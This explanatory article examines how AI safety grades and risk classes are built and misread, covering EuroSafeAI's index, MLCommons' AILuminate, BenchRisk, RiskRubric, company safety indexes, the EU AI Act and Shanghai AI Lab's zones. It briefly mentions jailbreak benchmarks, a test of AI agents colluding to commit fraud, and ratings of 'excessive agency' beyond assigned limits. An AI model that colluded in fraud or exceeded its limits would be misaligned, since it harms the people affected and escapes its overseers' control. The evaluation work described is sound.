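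Agreement was lower for manipulation, the category with the most tests. People agreed with each other at 0.79, but only at 0.66 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.71 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Samples for other categories were very small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to mark 12 answers, ten of them about CBRN weapons, so only five answers were left to check its judgement in that category. The judges also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades. The overall agreement with people makes serious favouritism unlikely, but the published figures can't rule it out because they aren't broken down by company.

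In another check, a person compared 96 altered requests with the originals and judged that 80 of them (83%) tested the same harm. For manipulation, half of the paraphrases and half of the changes in register failed. The check did not include the new framings or the requests to reconsider.

An error rate of 17% matters more for worst-case scores than for averages. If a rewording accidentally makes a request harmless, a model may lose marks for reasonably answering it, and in the worst-case view that one answer can set the score for the whole item. If errors were independent, the audited error rates would mean that about 42% of items have at least one faulty version among the paraphrase, the change in register and the simulated deployment. The errors probably aren't independent, because some requests are hard to rewrite. Not every fault would lower a score, either. Even so, the manipulation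 scores deserve less trust than the others.

### Adding capability to the grade

A model that agrees to help with an attack is more dangerous if it is good at the work. The dashboard therefore has a slider that brings capability into the grade, using this formula:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score from the tests, c is a general capability score from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and w is the weight the reader chooses. The grade depends only on safety at w = 0 and only on capability at w = 1, where the least capable model gets the highest grade. The published company grades appear to use w = 0.

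In a hypothetical example, Model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60. Model B is less safe but also much less capable, with scores of 65 and 20.

| Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 (A-) | 65 (B-) |
| 0.25 | 67.3 (B) | 68.5 (B) |
| 0.5 | 56.6 (C+) | 72.1 (B) |
| 1 | 40 (C-) | 80 (A-) |

The order changes at a weight of about 0.23. A reader can't determine from the test results whether 0.1 or 0.5 is the right weight, because that depends on how much capability contributes to harm.

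Real models can be less sensitive to the slider. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol a capability score of 47 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 36. GPT-5.6 Sol stays ahead until the weight reaches about 0.64 with their average safety scores, or about 0.80 with their worst-case scores. The two models differ a lot in safety and fairly little in capability, so their order is the same at most settings.

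The capability score combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, none of which measures whether a model can help to make a weapon. Whenever w is above zero, getting better at automating sales work would slightly lower a model's CBRN grade. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study published by the European Commission, also proposes combining capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, but through two triggers. If evaluators reported the two triggers separately, readers could see whether a warning came from what the model can do or from how it behaves.

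Artificial Analysis also changes its index often. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June and three more versions by the end of October. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, which the Systemic Risk Index uses. On version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 57. If Astra had a safety score of 80 and a reader set the weight to 0.5, switching to version 5 would lower its combined score from 61.3 to 58.7 and its grade from B- to C+.

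The amount of computing a model uses matters even more. Companies let users choose how much effort a model spends on a task. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on version 5 varies by 29 points between its lowest and highest effort settings. Emmerson and colleagues name the version of the capability index they used but not the effort setting.

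As models improve, high grades will become impossible at some weights. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on the capability index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. With a weight of 0.5, a model that capable would score only 59, a C+, even if it refused every harmful request. That grade may seem right to someone who believes that capability is dangerous in itself, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a company has good safeguards.

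### What 21 volunteers understood

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many volunteers gave a 4 or 5 to each of seven of these statements.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the worst case or the average | 17 |
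| I can easily find the source, methods and limitations behind a score | 15 |
| I understand how that choice can change the reading of a company's ranking | 14 |
| I can distinguish missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score cannot establish that an organisation is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

The difference between 20 and 10 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. At least ten volunteers agreed that they knew what the score represents but did not agree that they knew what it doesn't represent, and at most one did the reverse. If the two statements were equally easy to agree with, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

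The study is much too small to show how common the problem is. Even if the volunteers had been a random sample, 10 out of 21 would be compatible with a true share of about 28% to 68%. They were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so the share among the general public could fall outside that range.

The answers are also hard to interpret because the volunteers rated their own understanding. A person who admits not knowing a score's limits may use it more carefully than someone who wrongly feels sure. Every volunteer used the full dashboard, so the study can't show whether the adjustable settings helped. The researchers could test that by showing some people only the letters and others the dashboard, then asking both groups factual questions, such as whether an A- for CBRN weapons means a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

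### When a grade leaves the dashboard

The dashboard's adjustable settings help its users, but they also give each model several grades that someone could copy. In the average view with capability ignored, GPT-5.6 Sol gets an A- and DeepSeek V4 Pro a B-. In the worst-case view, they get a B- and a D. With the capability weight at 1, GPT-5.6 Sol gets a C and DeepSeek V4 Pro a B-. A supporter and a critic of either company could post genuine screenshots showing different grades, and people who saw only one screenshot would have no reason to suspect that other grades existed.

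The researchers' paper opens with a picture of the dashboard that shows the company grades but crops out the controls. The caption mentions both the worst-case and average views without identifying which one is pictured. The scores match the worst-case results for individual models given later in the paper. A reader who assumed they were averages would think DeepSeek's models typically earn a D, when their average scores are in the B- range.

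Emmerson and colleagues write that they do not intend the dashboard to certify anyone as safe, but a picture of company grades can easily give that impression. People also misunderstand what such grades cover. Social Media Today's *Assessing the Safety of AI Projects* presented an infographic of safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, as a review of popular "AI tools". But the institute grades companies, as in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), and several of its criteria, such as lobbying, do not measure how a particular chatbot behaves.

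The full dashboard shows its settings at the top, where they are easily cropped out of a screenshot. EuroSafeAI could put them in the same cell as the letter, for example "B+, worst case, capability ignored, two models". Someone could still copy only the letter, but a cropped screenshot of the grade would keep the most important conditions.

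## Safety grades for models and for companies

EuroSafeAI turns test scores into letter grades with fixed cut-offs. MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, grades most chatbots on its safety benchmark, AILuminate, by comparing them with other models, so a chatbot's grade can fall because another developer's model improved. The five grades are Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good and Excellent. Other organisations grade whole AI companies, which tells a buyer much less about any particular model.

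### What AILuminate tests

AILuminate covers 12 hazards, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, divide into three groups.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property |
| Contextual (harmful in some products but not in others) | Sexual content; financial, medical, legal and electoral advice |

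For an official test, MLCommons sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Developers can practise on a separate set of the same size. The prompts are written to imitate malicious or vulnerable users. Some of these users ask for harmful content outright, and others know a few tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. No prompts imitate a skilled attacker who adapts to the chatbot's answers. The test is also single-turn, with one response to each prompt, so it would miss a chatbot that gives in after ten messages.

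A group of AI models then judges whether each response violates MLCommons' rules. MLCommons trained some of these judges on answers that people had labelled, with three voting on each. Under the rules for specialised advice, a chatbot can give wrong medical advice and still pass if it adds a disclaimer, because the judges do not check accuracy.

MLCommons (2025) added French in version 1.1, the version described in its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* In June 2026, MLCommons still used the number 1.0 on its overview page, which listed Chinese as both available and in development. Its published Chinese results come from a version 0.5 demo with the models' names removed. A separate draft benchmark, also at version 0.5, tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) in English and includes prompts that combine text with images. None of these benchmarks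 covers voice.

### How MLCommons sets a grade

MLCommons calculates a chatbot's violation rate, which is the percentage of its responses that the judges count as violations, and divides it by the violation rate of a reference system.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of no more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
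| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons bases the reference rate on relatively open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It picks the two with the fewest violations and uses the worse of their rates.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses cut-offs of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. A chatbot whose violation rate stayed at 10% could get a different grade if the reference rate changed.

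| Reference rate | Chatbot's rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 0.40 | Very Good |
| 15.4% | 10% | 0.65 | Good |
| 6% | 10% | 1.67 | Fair |
| 3% | 10% | 3.33 | Poor |

The same thing could happen to the real models in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Google's Gemma 2 9b, a small open model, got a grade of Very Good in English. Its violation rate was therefore at most half the reference rate, which must have come from the second-best small open model. If another small open model matched Gemma, the reference rate would fall by at least half. The model that had set the old reference would then drop from Good to Fair or Poor, even though its answers had not changed.

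Grading against a reference model makes sense. If a small model that anyone can download refuses most harmful requests, a large company has little excuse for selling one that doesn't. The standard also rises as models improve. But the method only works if the reference model is reasonably safe.

The Chinese demo shows how lenient the grades can be when the reference does badly. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* imply that the reference had a violation rate of about 60% for indiscriminate weapons, so a chatbot with a rate of 85% would be Good. The limit for Fair is three times the reference rate, which is more than 100% for nine of the 12 hazards. A chatbot could violate the rules 99% of the time on those hazards and still be Fair. A violation rate of 20% would be Very Good for child sexual exploitation but only Good for hate, because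 the reference did worse on child sexual exploitation. MLCommons is still developing this test, and its judges tend to flag safe responses as violations, so the true rates may be much lower. But the formula would allow the same grades in a finished benchmark if the reference were bad enough.

Excellent is the only grade with a fixed cut-off, which is at most 12 violations in 12,000 responses. No system in the version 1.0 results met it, and at present even a perfect chatbot may be unable to. MLCommons designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, even though this meant flagging many harmless answers. If they flagged just 0.2% of harmless answers, a chatbot with no real violations would appear to have 24.

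False alarms push the other grades towards Good, whether a chatbot deserves a better or a worse one. Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less for these grades because they affect the reference too, but this is only partly true. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 8% and the reference's is 2%. The chatbot's rate is four times as high, so it should get a Poor. If the judges also flag 5% of harmless answers, the measured rates become 12.6% and 6.9%, and the chatbot gets a Fair. The researchers do warn that the margin of error can cover several grades.

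The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. A chatbot with a 60% violation rate for weapons and 0% for the other 11 hazards would have an overall rate of 5%. Against a reference rate of 15.4%, its overall grade would be Very Good, but its grade for weapons would be Poor if the reference rate for that hazard were the same. MLCommons publishes both kinds of grade, so a careful buyer could see the weakness.

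### One model with several grades

The same model can get different grades depending on its safeguards and the language of the test. MLCommons publishes the French grades separately.

| System | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 24.11, through the company's API | Fair | Not listed |
| Mistral Large 24.11, with output moderation | Good | Very Good |
| Gemma 2 9b | Very Good | Good |

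In English, adding a filter on Mistral Large's answers raised its grade from Fair to Good, so a grade quoted for "Mistral Large" alone could be either one. With the filter, Mistral Large did better than Gemma in French but worse in English. The reference rate may also differ between the languages, so these results don't show that Gemma behaves worse in French than in English.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid comparisons between languages or versions. Anyone who publishes a grade must also name the system, the benchmark, its version and language, and the date they looked up the grade. These rules give readers more context than a grade alone, but they don't require the reference rate or the grades for each hazard. Even careful publishers can get the required details wrong. For example, MLCommons' own page of French results describes the test as being in English.

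Attacks affect grades as much as languages do. In the jailbreak benchmark, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than on the ordinary safety test, and six of them fell by two grades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models got Very Good or Good on AILuminate "under standard use". But even the ordinary AILuminate prompts imitate people looking for harmful content, while most people use chatbots for things like emails and homework. The summary also doesn't mention the reference used in grading, and neither does one of MLCommons' own descriptions, in which the ratings depend only on the percentage of prompts a system handles badly.

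### BenchRisk and the reliability of a benchmark

A buyer who understands an AILuminate grade still has to decide whether the benchmark is good enough to act on. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, present BenchRisk, a way to score this. They reviewed the documents for 26 benchmarks and listed 57 "failure modes", or ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision. They also listed 196 measures that would make these failures less likely or less serious.

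Each failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity that McGregor and colleagues estimate between 0 and 1. A benchmark earns points for the risk it removes, where risk is likelihood times severity. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can keep adjusting their model until it scores well. The researchers give this a severity of 0.8. MLCommons limits how often developers can run the official AILuminate test, and the researchers estimate that this reduces the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. The researchers add up the points in five areas and convert each total to a score out of 100.

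| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-Private (puzzles) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| MLCommons' earlier version 0.5 | 21 | 34 | 48 | 36 | 66 | 41 |

Most benchmarks did very badly on longevity, which is how well a benchmark stays useful over time. Academics usually publish their test questions so that others can repeat their work, but developers can then train on them. AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private did better by keeping their questions secret. Comprehensiveness was also a common weakness, because nobody can write enough prompts to cover everything a general chatbot might do. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks included no measures to deal with a task too broad for the test to cover. AILuminate scored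 51 for comprehensiveness, which is a better guide to its limits than its mean score of 74.

AILuminate ranked first, but its own developers entered its scores, which the BenchRisk team then confirmed. Six of the 11 people who wrote the BenchRisk paper also helped write the AILuminate paper, which includes an early version of the BenchRisk checklist. Simple favouritism seems unlikely, since BBQ and MLCommons' version 0.5 also share authors with BenchRisk and scored much lower. AILuminate also leads ARC-AGI-Private by a wide margin. Still, people who helped write a checklist are likely to do well on it, and an outside team might have chosen different failure modes or severities.

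Outsiders would also disagree with each other. When five researchers separately scored the BBQ benchmark, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.53. A difference of a few points between the scores of two benchmarks therefore means little.

BenchRisk also rewards secrecy. AILuminate earns 0.7 points because MLCommons doesn't release its AI judges. If it did, a developer could put them inside a chatbot, block every answer they flagged, and get a perfect score. But secrecy also makes the grades harder for the public to check, because a company or customer who disputes a grade can't rerun the official judges to check for mistakes. McGregor and colleagues accept that a benchmark designed for decisions may be less useful to scientists.

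### RiskRubric's changing formula

The Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security nonprofit, launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to grade AI models from A to F. An automated system attacks each model and collects public information about it, then combines the results in six areas into a score out of 100. Catteddu (2026) announced in *RiskRubric Updates* that the alliance would also rate AI agents and MCP servers, which give models access to outside tools and data. The alliance planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026.

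The alliance is also changing the weights. The table includes an invented model whose behaviour stays the same.

| Area | Old weight | New weight | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 60 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 90 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 90 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 90 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 70 |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% | 90 |
| Excessive agency | 0% | 16% | 50 |

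If the overall score is a simple weighted average, this model's score falls from 82.5 to 75.6. Most of the drop comes from excessive agency, a new area that covers whether a system stays within its assigned limits. Catteddu says the weights will also vary between models, agents and servers, so an 80 for an agent won't mean quite the same as an 80 for a model.

Catteddu explains that the alliance dropped reputation because it mixed the company's record with the model's behaviour. Under the old formula, a company scandal could lower a model's score by up to five points, even if the model had nothing to do with it. The effect was small, but buyers who saw only the letter grade could not separate it from the test results.

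RiskRubric will also publish a confidence index based on how many separate testing systems contributed to a score. Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk are supplying the first three systems. The index is useful, but three systems that try similar attacks could all miss the same problem. The published conditions do not forbid testers from rating their own organisation's products, but testers must disclose when they do.

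### Grades for companies and their policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies. It ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top three scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The grades combine risk assessment with governance, transparency, safety frameworks, documented harms and preparations for severe failures. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing more about its decisions, even if its chatbot's answers don't change.

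*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, rates only the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Its 65 criteria are based partly on practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

These percentages are low partly because the researchers compared the companies with an ideal. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%, and Anthropic's 34% is 63% of that. But the companies still have real gaps. For example, seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and all 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

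The ratings measure what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do. A company could have an excellent policy and ignore it, or take careful precautions that it never wrote down. A company with weak models also needs fewer precautions than one with powerful models, so Cohere's score of 8% doesn't mean its models are more dangerous than Anthropic's. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives these companies a reason to promise less or to make vague promises that are hard to break.

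### From a company's grade to its model

People easily mistake company grades for claims about products, as in Social Media Today's review of "AI tools". The Future of Life Institute's own wording can encourage this mistake. Its 2026 summary says that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", which someone choosing a chatbot could reasonably take as a claim about Mistral's models.

Mistral's models might also be weak on safety, since Mistral came last when EuroSafeAI tested models directly. But the company's failing grade is poor evidence of that. MLCommons gave Mistral Large 24.11 a grade of Very Good in French, with a filter on its answers. This doesn't contradict the failing grade, because the MLCommons grade covers a single product from 2024 and the failing grade covers the whole company in 2026.

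Buyers can also use a company's grade when its model has none. xAI's Grok 3 met the requirements for AILuminate, but MLCommons lists it among the systems whose providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. Tencent and NVIDIA each have a model on the same list. A buyer who can't find a grade for Grok 3 might use xAI's F from the Safety Index instead. Refusing to allow testing or publish the results is a fair reason to trust a company less, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot would have failed.

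High grades can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's first place covers the whole company, yet its models differ in how often they refuse malicious requests. The grade also predates some of those models. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, more than three months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

eWeek handled the distinction well. Its headline refers to labs, and the article warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. It recommends using the index to compare how companies are run rather than to rank their products. The warning comes in the second paragraph, however, so people who share only the headline will leave it behind.

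## Risk classes in the EU AI Act and in other proposed schemes

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts AI into classes that determine what its makers must do. Whether a product is "high-risk" depends on what it is for, so the same model can be high-risk in one product and not in another. Whether a general-purpose model falls into a separate class, for models with "systemic risk", depends largely on how much computing was used to train it. Neither classification requires a safety test.

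### Two routes to "high-risk"

The rule on the European Commission's *Article 6* page classes AI systems as high-risk in two cases. The first covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second case covers uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

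A system with a use on the list can still escape the class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The law accepts this in four cases, where the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing proper human review
- does preparatory work for an assessment

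The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them using personal data. A company that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system, and show the documentation to the authorities if they ask.

The Act also bans some practices, which people often call "unacceptable risk". The Youth AI Safety Institute used the same words to rate ChatGPT for Teens, but its rating doesn't ban anything.

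### One model in four products

The invented model Heron shows how the rules work. Suppose four companies each build a product on it.

| Product | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe app | Not high-risk | Cooking is not on the list |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | High-risk | Recruitment is on the list, and ranking people involves profiling |
| Tool that puts the dates in job applications into one format | Probably not high-risk | Recruitment is on the list, but this is a narrow procedural task |
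| Assistant advertised for any office work | Probably high-risk | Its maker has not ruled out uses such as recruitment |

Heron's test results are the same in all four products. The ranking tool would be high-risk even if it never made a mistake, and the recipe app would stay outside the class even if it recommended poisonous mushrooms. The "high-risk" label therefore indicates which rules apply to a product, not how often it fails. The label is easy to confuse with OpenAI's "High", which describes what a model can do.

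The office assistant's risk class depends on how its maker describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's intended purpose comes from its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If these present a system as useful for almost anything, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service does not exclude them if the advertising encourages them.

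A company can therefore take a product out of the high-risk class by changing how it describes the product everywhere, without changing the model. A company that really stops selling a tool to recruiters reduces its use in recruitment, which makes this less of a loophole. The rules also cover customers who find new uses. If a restaurant chain repurposed the recipe app to rank applicants for kitchen jobs, the chain could take on the legal duties of the system's provider. According to *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, the authorities may treat linked systems as one, so a company can't escape the high-risk class by splitting the ranking tool into harmless-looking modules.

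Companies classify their own products under the supervision of national authorities, so "not high-risk" may be a company's conclusion that nobody else has checked. Companies have also had little official help with hard cases. The law required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published a draft in May and had not finalized it by early September. The final guidelines will not bind the courts.

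The definition of the class can also change while a product stays the same. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on someone would count, but software that shortens waiting times usually would not. Another law firm, Reed Smith, says in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* that the amendment also took AI in machinery out of the high-risk rules.

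### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and can be built into other companies' products. Such a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure.

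A common rule of thumb for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above it. The extra text would change the model's legal position but would probably make little difference to what the model can do.

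A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but compute doesn't directly measure what the resulting model can do. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can therefore contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

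A grade on EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index does not mean that the law treats a model as having systemic risk. The index borrows its four risk categories from the EU's Code of Practice, but it includes the small model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Meta trained that model's base version on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb, about a fourteenth of the legal threshold. It is still reasonable to test whether a small model helps with dangerous requests.

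The high-risk and systemic-risk classes are also independent. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it uses a tiny model, while a recipe app may not be high-risk even if it runs on one of the world's most powerful models.

### When the rules apply

The July amendment postponed the high-risk rules, so older articles often give the wrong dates. The dates here are current and come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

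| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties and of the bans |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under EU safety law |

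As of October 2026, a recruitment tool can fit the EU AI Act's definition of high-risk, but its maker does not yet have the duties that come with that class. A product advertised as "high-risk under the EU AI Act" may therefore not have passed the checks the law will eventually require.

### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act's classes as too coarse, with "no room for finer distinctions". They are indeed too coarse to help an engineer decide whether a chatbot's false statements are a bigger problem than a recommendation system that has become less accurate over time. But the classes are meant to settle whether certain legal duties apply, and a yes-or-no answer is enough for that.

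CORTEX is a proposed alternative that produces a composite score from 0 to 1, divided into five bands. Its developers sorted more than 1,200 recorded AI failures into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. To score a vulnerability, an assessor multiplies its likelihood by its impact, with extra weight on severe outcomes. The assessor then adjusts the result for the sensitivity of the setting, the applicable governance rules, technical exposure, the conditions of deployment, and the risk left after safeguards. Finally, a simulation varies the inputs to show how much the score could change.

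CORTEX accounts for more of the qualifying conditions than most schemes, but its score doesn't show them. A reader who sees 0.5 cannot tell whether a system has a serious flaw behind good safeguards or a modest flaw with none. The band can also hide the spread of the simulated scores. If the five bands were equally wide, simulated scores from 0.35 to 0.65 would fall into three of them. A report that gave only the middle band would make the result look much more certain than it is.

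Incident records are a weak basis for estimating likelihood because they include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, not the occasions when a system worked. Thirty failures could be alarming or not, depending on how many systems were in use. The governance adjustment is also a problem because it draws on frameworks such as the EU AI Act. If an assessor used a system's legal class as an input, politicians could change its CORTEX score by amending the law, without any change to the system.

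### Coloured zones from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, to develop a framework that places models in green, yellow or red zones. An assessor considers the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible together. A "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" marks a threat scenario that could lead to it. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should not continue to develop or deploy a model in the red zone until they have reduced the risk.

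Each colour comes with instructions, so it is easy to act on. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the colours to 18 models in seven risk areas. No model reached the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research, and most were yellow for persuasion.

Yellow covers two different kinds of finding in these results. For persuasion, the lab found that most models influenced opinions effectively. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most models were yellow, which is closer to OpenAI's practice of "treating" a model as High.

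The zones also don't show changes in score within a zone. The lab reports that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattacks, although every model was still green. The lab stopped testing on 10 July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so the green ratings for cyberattacks don't cover the models that people use now.

The lab left one result without a colour zone. This was its test of whether several AI agents would work together to commit fraud, a risk that can't be judged from a model's capability alone. That was a good decision, because a colour would have suggested that the danger came from a single model, when it also depends on how many agents there are and what they can do together.

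### Risk Profiles and biological tiers

In 2023, researchers at Credo AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, proposed Risk Profiles, a standard template for describing an AI system's risks by category. They filled in the template for several well-known products using public information. A profile is a document rather than a grade, so it has space for the conditions behind the assessment. But it takes longer to read than a colour rating, and public information about a product often comes from the company that makes it.

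*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) includes a table that assigns ten uses of AI in biology to risk tiers from Low to High. The tiers are based on what the AI can do, how easily people can get it, and how bad the consequences of misuse could be. Each row also lists a benefit, a route to misuse, a point where somebody could intervene, and a reason for the tier.

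| Use | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Low | The risk is indirect |
| Protein design | Moderate | The tier depends on context, and access to DNA synthesis is a leading concern |
| Automated laboratory experiments | High | The danger grows with the system's autonomy and access to tools |

Chan and colleagues describe a tier as "a function of context". They rate protein design Moderate by itself, but would raise the tier if the user also had access to DNA synthesis, worked inside a trusted institution, or let an AI system run the experiments.

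Adjusting the tier for context describes risk more accurately than giving each tool a fixed tier, but the table still puts "Moderate" in its own cell, where it is easy to copy without the reason. Two assessors could also disagree about how far a context should raise the tier, because there is no formula. Chan and colleagues present the tiers as a guide for coordinating governance, not as a validated score.

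### Do "High" and "CB-1" mean the same thing?

Companies' own thresholds are just as hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their thresholds for biological weapons. The lower thresholds look alike.

| Threshold | Who would get help | What the help would lead to | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
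| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 overlap most. Both concern people without advanced training who want to use known weapons. But CB-1 includes deployment, while High requires only that the model help to create a threat, so a model that helped novices produce a weapon but not deploy it could be High without reaching CB-1. Google DeepMind refers to resources instead of expertise. Anterola and colleagues read this as implying a similar level of skill, although an amateur may have ample resources and an expert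 may have few.

The companies have also reached different conclusions. As a precaution, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as past CB-1 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's own level. Readers can't tell from the labels whether Gemini was less helpful to an attacker or Google DeepMind wanted stronger evidence before applying the label.

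Different tests could produce the same disagreement. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised laboratory study of 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks. A company could reasonably report significant help if it relied on the first kind of test, or no significant help if it relied on the second.

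### Expected harm as a common scale

Anterola and colleagues propose comparing misuse thresholds by expected harm, meaning the yearly harm that AI adds to what attackers would cause without it. They multiply this by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model anyone can use through a public service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model anyone can download.

For cyberattacks, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Their reference point is $1 billion, so a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to stay below it. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability levels, this result depends on how the model is released.

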